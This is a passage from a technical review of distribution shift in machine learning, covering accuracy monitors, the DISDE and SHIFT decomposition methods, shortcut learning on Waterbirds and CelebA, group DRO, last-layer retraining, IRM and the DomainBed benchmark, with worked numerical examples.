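High confidence is somewhat reasonable in this setting. At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname is right at least 90% of the time, even for a stranger. But the model is just as confident about the people for whom the guess is wrong, which makes the detector's task difficult.

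Wang and colleagues then tested existing models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. They couldn't measure ρ for these questions, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and consistent when these things appeared together more often. For two smaller open models, the detectors also got steadily worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions where it was highest. This is weaker evidence about surface cues than the results for invented people, because things that appear together in an encyclopedia are often truly related, and a wrong answer that is nearly right may be hard to detect for that reason alone.

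### Which failures a monitor can catch

Monitors work best when the cause of the errors also makes the model uncertain or detectably changes the inputs. Blur and noise usually do both, and ATC predicted accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images to within about five percentage points on average. Missing coverage often changes the inputs enough for a domain classifier to detect, but the results for new subgroups suggest that the team shouldn't trust a predicted accuracy when coverage is missing.

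If training doesn't determine which rule a model learns, comparing several models is more useful than examining one. Models that learned different rules will disagree on inputs for which those rules give different predictions, as the fifty ImageNet classifiers often did on ObjectNet. Comparing models doesn't help when every run learns the same rule.

A surface cue that no longer predicts the label is easiest to miss when all the models rely on it and remain confident. A domain classifier may detect a change, such as the disappearance of boulders from the pictures, but it can't show whether the animal classifier depended on them. The tests that erase, isolate or contradict a cue can show this if someone already suspects the boulders. None of these monitors will detect a change in the labelling convention alone.

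Labelling a few new examples gives an estimate of accuracy in all of these cases. Garg and colleagues call fresh labels prohibitively expensive, particularly when the distribution keeps changing, but measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels than training does. If a classifier gets 80% of new pictures right, a random sample of 200 labelled ones will usually estimate its accuracy to within about six percentage points. That is no more precise than ATC on an easy shift, but it doesn't depend on the kind of shift.

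## Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

A few hundred labelled pictures from a new site are enough to estimate how far accuracy has fallen there, but not to explain the fall. If the team also has labelled pictures from the old sites, it can look for the causes by comparing the classifier's errors on similar inputs from both places. Cai and colleagues turned this comparison into a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which requires enough new labels to evaluate a model but not enough to train one.

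### A shared distribution of inputs

To check whether the relation between input and label has changed, the team has to measure the error at both places on the same mix of inputs. This only works for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in training and in use, its density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

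This is high only where p and q are both high, and zero where either is zero. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x given the labels it has in training, and R_Q(x) the same for the labels in use. The total rise in loss, E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P], is then the sum of three parts:

- Harder inputs: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]. The mix of inputs changes from the training mix to the shared one, while the relation to the label stays as it was in training. This part is large if the shared inputs are ones the model already found hard.
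- Changed relation: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]. The mix stays the same and only the relation changes.
- Rare or unseen inputs: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]. The relation is now the new one, and the mix changes from the shared one to the one in use.

Reweighting the existing pictures has the same effect as sampling from the shared distribution, which can't be done directly. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new pictures estimates the probability π(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) that a picture is new. Each old picture gets the weight π(x) and each new one the weight 1 − π(x), so pictures that clearly come from one place get weights near zero.

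Suppose the cameras take three types of picture, and the old sites never have snow:

| | Share, old sites | Share, new site | π | Share, shared distribution | Error, old sites | Error, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: daylight | 75% | 25% | 0.25 | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| B: night | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| C: snow | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0% | – | 50% |

The weights for the old pictures are 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for type A and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for type B, which gives the 60:40 mix. The new pictures give the same mix. The error rises by 25.5 points, from 8% at the old sites to 33.5% at the new one. On the shared mix, it is 10.4% with the old error rates and 14.4% with the new ones. Harder inputs therefore account for 2.4 points of the rise (8% to 10.4%), a changed relation for 4.0 (10.4% to 14.4%), and rare or unseen inputs for 19.1 (14.4% to 33.5%).

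These numbers depend on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues also consider making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which would give A and B equal shares and split the fall into 4.0, 5.0 and 16.5 points. They found that the choice had little effect on their qualitative conclusions, but they warn that the boundary between harder inputs and rare or unseen ones is somewhat arbitrary.

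A more serious problem is that the 19.1 points needn't come from thin coverage. The classifier may do badly on snowy pictures because it never trained on any, because snow hides the animals from any classifier, or because the new team labels such pictures by a different convention. The old data contain no labels for snowy pictures, so the new labels can't be compared with old ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* states formally that if some new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the average change in the relation between inputs and labels is undefined over the new inputs.

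Its solution is to pair old inputs with nearby new ones, using a form of optimal transport (roughly, the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement), and to compare the labels within each pair. The result is well defined, but it measures something slightly different from a change in the labelling rule. Two neighbouring inputs can have different labels even if the same rule assigned both, so the measure can be above zero when the rule hasn't changed.

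Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, leaves the model out of the comparison altogether and trains two domain classifiers. One sees only the input, and the other sees the input and its label. The measure is the difference between their cross-entropy losses on held-out data,

D = CE(source | input) − CE(source | input, label).

If knowing the label as well as the input makes it easier to tell which source an example came from, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed. Suppose the old and new teams photograph the same mix of animals, and a tenth of the pictures show hares, which only the old team labels "rabbit". With ideal classifiers, D is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

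Oda also proves that D can't exceed ln 2 minus the information the input alone gives about the source. For snowy pictures, the source can be identified from the input alone, so D would be near zero however the labels had changed. Oda therefore recommends treating a small D as inconclusive when inputs from different sources are easy to tell apart. Even a large D measures only how much the relation changed, not how much accuracy fell as a result.

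### Missing variables in tables of records

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained models on US census records to predict whether a person had a job. In one experiment, they left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, so two people with identical records can have different chances of being employed in the two states. In the other experiments, the training data contained only, or mostly, people aged 25 or under. These are the resulting splits, in percentage points, with standard errors of roughly one point or less:

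| Training data → test data | Harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method found the planted cause each time, and the matching remedies worked. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were merely under-represented, giving their existing records more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Most of the loss in that case still counted as "rare or unseen", so a large figure in that category doesn't always mean the team has to collect new data.

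The best evidence on naturally occurring shifts comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They applied DISDE to census and traffic records from different states, cities and years. Among 169 pairs of old and new data in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, the main cause was usually a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The paper gives the share of such pairs as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another.

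The table shows the seven pairs examined most closely. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy across many models that a straight-line fit on old accuracy explains.

| Prediction task and shift | Fall, points | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
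| Change of address, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000, mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers designed the last pair to be a covariate shift. Accuracy on the line holds fairly well for that pair and for the change of year, but poorly for the five pairs in which the relation changed most. The pattern is loose, because the taxi data have the largest share of changed relation but a middling R² rather than the lowest.

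Liu and colleagues suspect that relations change so often in tabular data because tables leave out variables that matter. A photograph usually contains most of what an annotator needs to label it, so the same picture should get the same label anywhere unless the labelling is very noisy. Their result therefore can't be applied to image classifiers. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the study, and its 2025 revision covers eight data sets and 172 pairs. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

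A missing variable can also create surface cues. If education isn't among a model's inputs, the model will use whatever is correlated with education in West Virginia, and these substitutes become less reliable where the correlation is weaker. The "changed relation" in the data and the "surface cue" in the model are then the same problem.

The fall in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico may be an example. To find where it arose, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place, weighted both towards the shared distribution, and trained a small decision tree to identify the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were college-educated people in business, finance, law and education, among other fields. Since these jobs depend on communication, the researchers guessed that language was involved and added each person's proficiency in English to the data. The fall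 shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

This fits their explanation, but proficiency in English also separates many Puerto Ricans from most Californians. A model that had learned in California to associate poor English with low income would predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, and would often be right even if incomes there were lower for unrelated reasons. English proficiency could therefore be a surface cue that happens to help. Adding it brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

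### Finding the subgroups that lose most

An average fall in accuracy can hide a much larger fall in part of the population, and different parts can lose accuracy for different reasons. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-stage method called SHIFT.

1. The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth worrying about. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size loses more than that amount, separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation. One part of the data proposes the subgroup and another part tests it, which guards against subgroups that look bad by chance.
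2. If a subgroup fails, SHIFT tests whether a shift in just one variable, or a small set of variables, would account for the loss.

The second stage flags a variable when the data do not rule it out as a sufficient explanation. With few data, it may flag many variables, so a flagged variable is a possible explanation to investigate.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. For both kinds of shift, the number of emergency department visits best explained the loss. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, changes in the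 inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

The number of emergency visits is a sensible predictor of readmission, and nothing suggests that using it was a mistake. The problem was that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. If the team had checked only which feature the model depended on, they might have removed a useful variable.

Singh and colleagues also studied a model predicting public health insurance when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half the Louisiana data. Changes in the inputs and in their relation to the outcome both contributed, which agrees with the mixed result of Liu and colleagues for the same two states. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, gave an AUC of 74.8%, compared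 with 73.0% for retraining it on everything. The confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall, though it is a smaller change.

### Difficult inputs, and for whom

DISDE calls an input "hard" if the model often gets it wrong. The same input may not be hard for other models, since a shortcut can make one model fail on easy pictures.

In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) measured the difficulty of test images without using their labels. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, averaged the probabilities the networks gave to each class. The entropy of this average, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, is zero if all ten networks confidently agree and ln 10, or about 2.3, if the average is spread evenly over the ten classes. The image's confusion score is this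 entropy averaged over the course of training.

The mean confusion score was 0.36 on the original test images, 0.55 and 0.54 on two remade test sets, and 0.64 on CINIC-10, a noisier collection with the same classes. Accuracy fell in nearly the same order, from 83% to 71%, 69% and 57%. Most of the additional mistakes were on images with high scores. Şimşek and colleagues could also predict the accuracy of other networks on the new sets. They took each network's accuracy on the original images at each level of confusion and reweighted it to match the mix of levels in the new set. This worked best for the first remade set, so a larger share of confusing images explains most of the fall there.

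These images confuse networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they may not be hard in general. An image can get a high score because the training set contained few like it, or because it has features that several classes share, such as a plain white background. Human judgements like those Engstrom and colleagues used for ImageNetV2 are better evidence of general difficulty, because the people had not learned from the training set.

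Mistakes that seem to come from shortcuts mostly had low scores. The networks agreed that some planes above the sea were ships, that dogs with pointed ears were cats, and that birds with spread wings against a blue sky were planes. Wrongly labelled images, such as cars labelled as trucks, also had low scores. Reweighting by confusion misses both kinds of error, and Şimşek and colleagues attribute its poor predictions for CINIC-10 to that data set's many wrong labels. They identified the apparent shortcuts by looking at the images and did not test whether changing the background changed the answer.

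### Where a shortcut appears in the split

The same shortcut can appear as a change in the inputs or as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, depending on how the team describes the inputs.

Suppose bobcats and coyotes are equally common, every picture shows the tail clearly, and a classifier answers "bobcat" whenever it detects a boulder. The boulder gives the right answer in 95% of the old pictures, whichever animal they show, and in 50% of the new ones. The error therefore rises from 5% to 50%. DISDE can compare whole pictures, or it can compare only some feature of them, and the 45 points divide quite differently:

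| Compared by | Harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 7.2 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Boulder only | 0 | 45 | 0 |

If we compare whole pictures, the failure looks like covariate shift, because the tail determines the correct label at both the old sites and the new one, and the only change is that exceptions to the boulder rule have become more common. If the training set had contained no exceptions, all the lost points would count as "rare or unseen", just as they would if the problem were thin coverage. If we consider only whether a picture contains a boulder, the whole loss looks like a changed relation. Half the pictures contain a boulder at both places, but a picture with a boulder shows a bobcat 95% of the time at the old sites and 50% at the new one.

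Even when whole inputs are compared, a shortcut's failure can count as a changed relation between input and label rather than as covariate shift. In the simplified Coloured MNIST, shape doesn't fully determine the label, so the correct odds for a given image change when colour stops being reliable. A model that follows colour loses 80 points of accuracy, of which 71.4 would count as a changed relation.

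Cai and colleagues made the comparison by learned features in a study of satellite images. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and new ones from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with DANN, one of the methods that use a domain classifier to make a network's internal features alike for old and new images. Using the features in each network's second-to-last layer, they divided the lost accuracy as follows:

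| | Harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features of old and new images more alike, but it was no more accurate on the new images. Most of its loss in accuracy had shifted from changed inputs to a changed relation, meaning that the same features now went with different kinds of land use. Reliance on a surface cue could cause this, as could training that merged the features of different land uses to make old and new images match.

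The zero for ERM doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A network's internal features can include both the cue and the core feature, even if its answer depends mostly on the cue. Comparing pictures by those features is then much like comparing the whole pictures. Comparing them by the final output alone can also miss a shortcut. If only the share of exceptions changes between the two places, the earlier linear classifier, which adds a tail score and a boulder cue, is wrong equally often in both at any given output value. Its fall in accuracy would be attributed entirely to a change in inputs, although every mistake involves a misleading boulder.

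The team can identify a surface cue only if it suspects one and records it for each picture. DISDE allows grouping by label as well, so the team can group pictures by both the animal and whether a boulder is present. If the error for each of the four combinations is about the same at both places, the fall in accuracy comes from a change in how often the combinations occur. A large error on bobcats without boulders and coyotes with them would then suggest that the boulder explains the fall, provided that the change isn't just in how common each animal is.

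Those pictures might also be darker or show the animal from further away, so the team still needs to edit the cue. It could add or erase boulders in the new pictures so that boulders and the animal appear together as often as they did at the old sites, and make similar edits elsewhere in the pictures as a control. The team can then estimate how much of the fall the cue explains by taking the accuracy gained from the boulder edits and subtracting any change from the control edits. To check for a change in labelling convention, the team can ask one group of annotators to relabel a random sample from both places without telling them where each picture came from. If the fall largely disappears under the new labels, the two original groups of annotators labelled differently, and changing the classifier's features would not have fixed the problem.

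## What happens when training removes the surface cue

If a model loses accuracy because it relies on a surface cue, training that stops it from using the cue should restore the accuracy. If the accuracy doesn't recover, that is evidence against the cue as the cause only if someone has checked that the model stopped using it. A recovery doesn't prove the cue was the cause either, because many of these training methods also give more weight to rare kinds of input, which could help a model that had too few examples of them.

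### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. Of the other 240 (5%), only 56 show a waterbird on land.

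In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of this data set that varied in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of bird and background.

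| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the background cue causes the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls as the match between bird and background gets closer. Nearly all of the lost accuracy returns when the background is removed, so the networks could recognise the birds all along.

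A low score alone doesn't show that a network learned a surface correlation from its training pictures. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from those pictures that water goes with waterbirds, yet it did about as badly as the network trained with a 95% match. Thin coverage is a likely cause, since the grey-background pictures had no scenery, although the network's earlier training on ImageNet may also have linked some birds to some scenery.

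### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss of model θ on the training examples in group g).

In the simplified Coloured MNIST, suppose one group is the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other is the rest. The colour rule has an error of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in both. ERM selects the colour rule because its average error is 10%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. Group DRO selects the shape rule because its error in the worse group is 25%, compared with 100% for the colour rule.

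Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and trains the network to reduce the weighted loss. It needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the cue in advance.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. Once the network fits every training picture, the loss is almost zero in every group, so minimising the average loss and minimising the highest group loss no longer favour different networks. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. On Waterbirds, group DRO helped somewhat, reaching 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM.

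Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a much stronger penalty on the weights, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO then reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while ERM fell to 21.3%. The network trained with ERM kept its average loss low by fitting the larger groups rather than the smallest ones. This agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that a penalty can increase reliance on a cue. After further tuning of both methods, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM.

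### Retraining only the last layer

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose leaves most of the network alone:

1. Train the network on all the data with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the classes.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common.

The table compares their results with those of group DRO. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they amount to in-distribution accuracy.

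| Data and cue | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI, negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

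Average accuracy falls in every row, as we should expect when a model gives up a cue that worked on most of the training distribution. The drop would be odd if the method had only improved coverage.

However, balancing the groups also balances the labels. About 77% of the Waterbirds training pictures show landbirds, so some of the improvement on waterbirds might come from correcting a general bias towards predicting "landbird". The grey-background test suggests that this effect is small, because the ERM network was trained on the unbalanced labels and still classified at least 93.7% of each kind of bird correctly. There is no such check for CelebA, where blond people are also a minority.

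On CivilComments, the worst group remains 17 points below the average after retraining. Either the model still relies partly on the cue, or those comments are harder to classify for another reason.

### Was the core feature there all along?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks trained with ERM had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight in the last layer. Their Waterbirds networks may already have learned about birds from ImageNet, so the team also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those used to demonstrate simplicity bias, with a digit on top as the cue and a harder image below as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could predict the label from the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked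 for some types of lower image but not for photographs of cars and trucks.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) seems to contradict that earlier work. It found that shortcuts are spread through the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the cue and deeper layers mostly losing the core feature.

Their method compares a network trained on clean data, where the background is random, with one trained on skewed data, where they had matched the background to the bird in 127 of every 128 pictures. They then train networks in which some layers learn from clean data and the others from skewed data. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error on clean test pictures was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The mixed networks fell in between:

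- With skewed features and a clean last layer, about 67% of the additional error disappeared, which leaves an error of roughly 7%.
- With clean features and a skewed last layer, almost all of it disappeared.

The first result largely agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues. Across four architectures, a clean last layer removed 67–80% of the additional error on Waterbirds. The remaining 20–33% came from earlier layers, which no longer provided the core feature in a form the new last layer could use as effectively.

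But "underweighted" does not fully explain the second result, in which a last layer trained on skewed data did little harm if the features beneath it came from clean training. The shortcut therefore depended on earlier layers that made the background easy to detect, as well as on a last layer that used it. All these figures are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, as were those in Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments.

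### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues that keeps the sources of the training data separate, doesn't require labels for the cue. Each source is an environment. The method splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which uses them. In the terms of *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), with Rₑ as the expected loss in environment e, the problem is to

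minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

In the original Coloured MNIST, the best classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first training set and 90% confident in the second. The constraint rules colour out because no single colour-based classifier is best in both sets. The constraint allows shape because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both.

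The constraint is hard to enforce. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the problem generally infeasible because each candidate representation requires solving a second optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation in practice. Their main guarantee covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments.

Even a perfect IRM solution can contain a surface cue. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 80% of the first set and 90% of the second, and each digit also has a border whose shade agrees in 90% of the first and 80% of the second. Suppose also that the two cues are right or wrong independently. Each cue alone fails the test, but a feature that counts how many of the two point to each label passes it. When the cues agree, they are right 97% of the time in either set, and when they disagree, both labels are equally likely. This feature gets 85%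 right in training, 10 points more than shape, so IRM would use it, even though it would fail badly if both cues reversed.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, generalises this objection. In the linear setting it analyses, IRM can fail unless the training environments outnumber the dimensions of the surface cue. A nonlinear classifier can come close to satisfying IRM's constraint in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data that differ enough from the training data.

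### DomainBed: the methods against a strong baseline

Researchers know the cue in Waterbirds and have labelled it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) tests methods in a setting closer to the usual one, where the cue is not labelled. Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image collections, each divided into domains such as camera sites or styles of picture. They trained networks on all but one of a collection's domains, tested them on the one left out, and compared ERM with eight correction methods. Including repeats and different settings, they trained 45,900 networks.

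| | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven collections | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by as much as a point. ERM also did better than the published results of specialised methods on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that this was due to their larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since randomly recolouring the training pictures makes colour a less reliable cue. The ERM baseline may therefore already rely on fewer shortcuts.

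Later work hasn't overturned the result. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, cite a series of studies in which no single method beat ERM across a range of data sets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe independent benchmark results as mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the best correction methods.

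### Harmless cues or ineffective methods?

DomainBed's result could mean that its image collections contain few harmful cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a change of domain alters the relation between image and label only in Coloured MNIST. In the other six collections, it probably changes only the images. But a shortcut can also fail under such covariate shift if exceptions to the cue become more common. OODSelect also found test pictures in Terra Incognita on which better models did worse, so the cues there may be harmful.

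Another explanation, suggested by the Coloured MNIST rows, is that the methods often fail to remove the cue. Researchers know that colour is misleading in this dataset, yet all nine methods scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. That criterion rewards networks that use colour. When they chose settings with labelled images from the test domain, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points. They don't regard this as a valid benchmark, because a developer wouldn't have those labels, but the result shows that the standard way of choosing settings can cancel the benefit of a method that works.

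Group DRO had a further disadvantage in DomainBed, where each group was a whole domain. On Waterbirds, the groups separate birds on their usual background from birds on the other one. In the camera-trap data, each group is a site, so if bobcats appear beside boulders at every training site, giving some sites more weight doesn't remove the correlation. We therefore can't infer from group DRO's failure on camera traps whether a background cue caused the loss in accuracy.

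Delzer and Bender examined how well corrections work when exceptions are very scarce, both in training and in the validation data used to choose settings. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a network's outputs to find or suppress the cue. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training set to break the correlation. (Bender led the work that introduced it, so an independent comparison would be useful.)

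They also found that many methods need group labels, and that an automated tool for finding the groups struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation data contained so few exceptions that choosing settings also became unreliable. The high scores on Waterbirds therefore show what is possible with a known cue and enough labelled exceptions, which few teams have.

Removing one cue may also leave a model more vulnerable to being misled by another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the core feature and each cue add or subtract a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose the tail counts for 2, the boulder for 3 and an infrared tint for 1.5. When the boulder is misleading and the tint is helpful, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model answers correctly. If training removes only the tint, the total drops to −1 and its answer is wrong.

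In Alavi's model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it may not raise it. When the boulder and the tint both mislead, removing the tint improves the total from −2.5 to −1, which still gives a wrong answer. Removing the boulder instead would get every group right. So when correcting for one cue brings no improvement, other cues could still be causing the errors. Deep networks trained on images with four inserted cues showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

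### When reliance falls but accuracy stays low

The remaining possibility is that something other than the cue causes most of the loss. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that measure reliance on the cue as well as accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues report one such experiment for texture. It uses Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures, and tests networks on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. "Shape choices" is the share of answers that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

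| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape choices | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, then a new last layer trained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% |

Training on stylised images nearly quadrupled the share of shape choices in the conflict test but raised accuracy on renditions by only about three percentage points. That network was also much worse on ordinary photographs, which may hide some of the benefit, and the conflict test is a disputed measure of reliance on texture. Still, all of these networks classified fewer than 28% of the renditions correctly. If reliance on texture were the main cause of the loss, accuracy should have recovered much more. A lack of renditions in the training data is a better candidate, since CLIP's accuracy on renditions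 depended heavily on having them in its training data.

Using a nine-class version of ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a model's last layer on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. Accuracy rose significantly on new pictures with swapped backgrounds, but only slightly on renditions such as paintings. They think the second gain was small because renditions differ from photographs mainly in ways other than background.

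Multimodal reward models are an intermediate case. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. A multimodal one scores answers to questions about images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models separately on three collections of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. The models picked the better answer in 91.4% of held-out pairs from the collection they were trained on, but in only 68.1% on average when tested on a different collection.

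The wording of the answers was a powerful cue. When Li and colleagues left out the images in both training and testing, in-distribution accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In one collection, the worse answers were good ones with false details inserted, so a model could recognize them by their irrelevant description. Length was an unreliable cue too, since the better answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs in one collection and 31.5% in another.

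To counter this, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full one and gave more weight to pairs on which the text-only model failed. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, recovering 10.4 of the 23.3 points lost. The researchers only had to suspect that the models were neglecting the images; they didn't have to identify a particular phrase.

The remaining 12.9 points could come from text cues the method didn't fully remove, from unfamiliar images and questions, or from differences in what each collection counts as a better answer. Li and colleagues also found that the uncorrected models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on OOD pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. This supports their explanation, but the gap probably overstates the effect of text cues, because the pairs the text-only model got wrong may include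 more that are hard or mislabelled.

### Choosing the remedy from the kind of shift

If models do worse on new data for several reasons, the best remedy should depend on the kind of shift. Jiang and Teney tested whether a program could learn to choose the remedy in advance. They resampled existing data sets to create many training sets with known imbalances in the labels, the values of a cue, and how often cue and label agree. They trained models on each set with ERM, group DRO and three simpler corrections. They then trained a selector to predict, from a short description of a training set, which methods would come within five percentage points of the lowest worst-group error.

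On new data sets and shifts, using the method the selector chose gave significantly lower worst-group error than always using the same method. A method that does poorly on average across benchmarks can therefore still be the right choice in some cases, and ERM's strong average doesn't mean surface cues are harmless everywhere. However, Jiang and Teney built the imbalances themselves, and in their main experiments the selector also had labels for the suspected cue.

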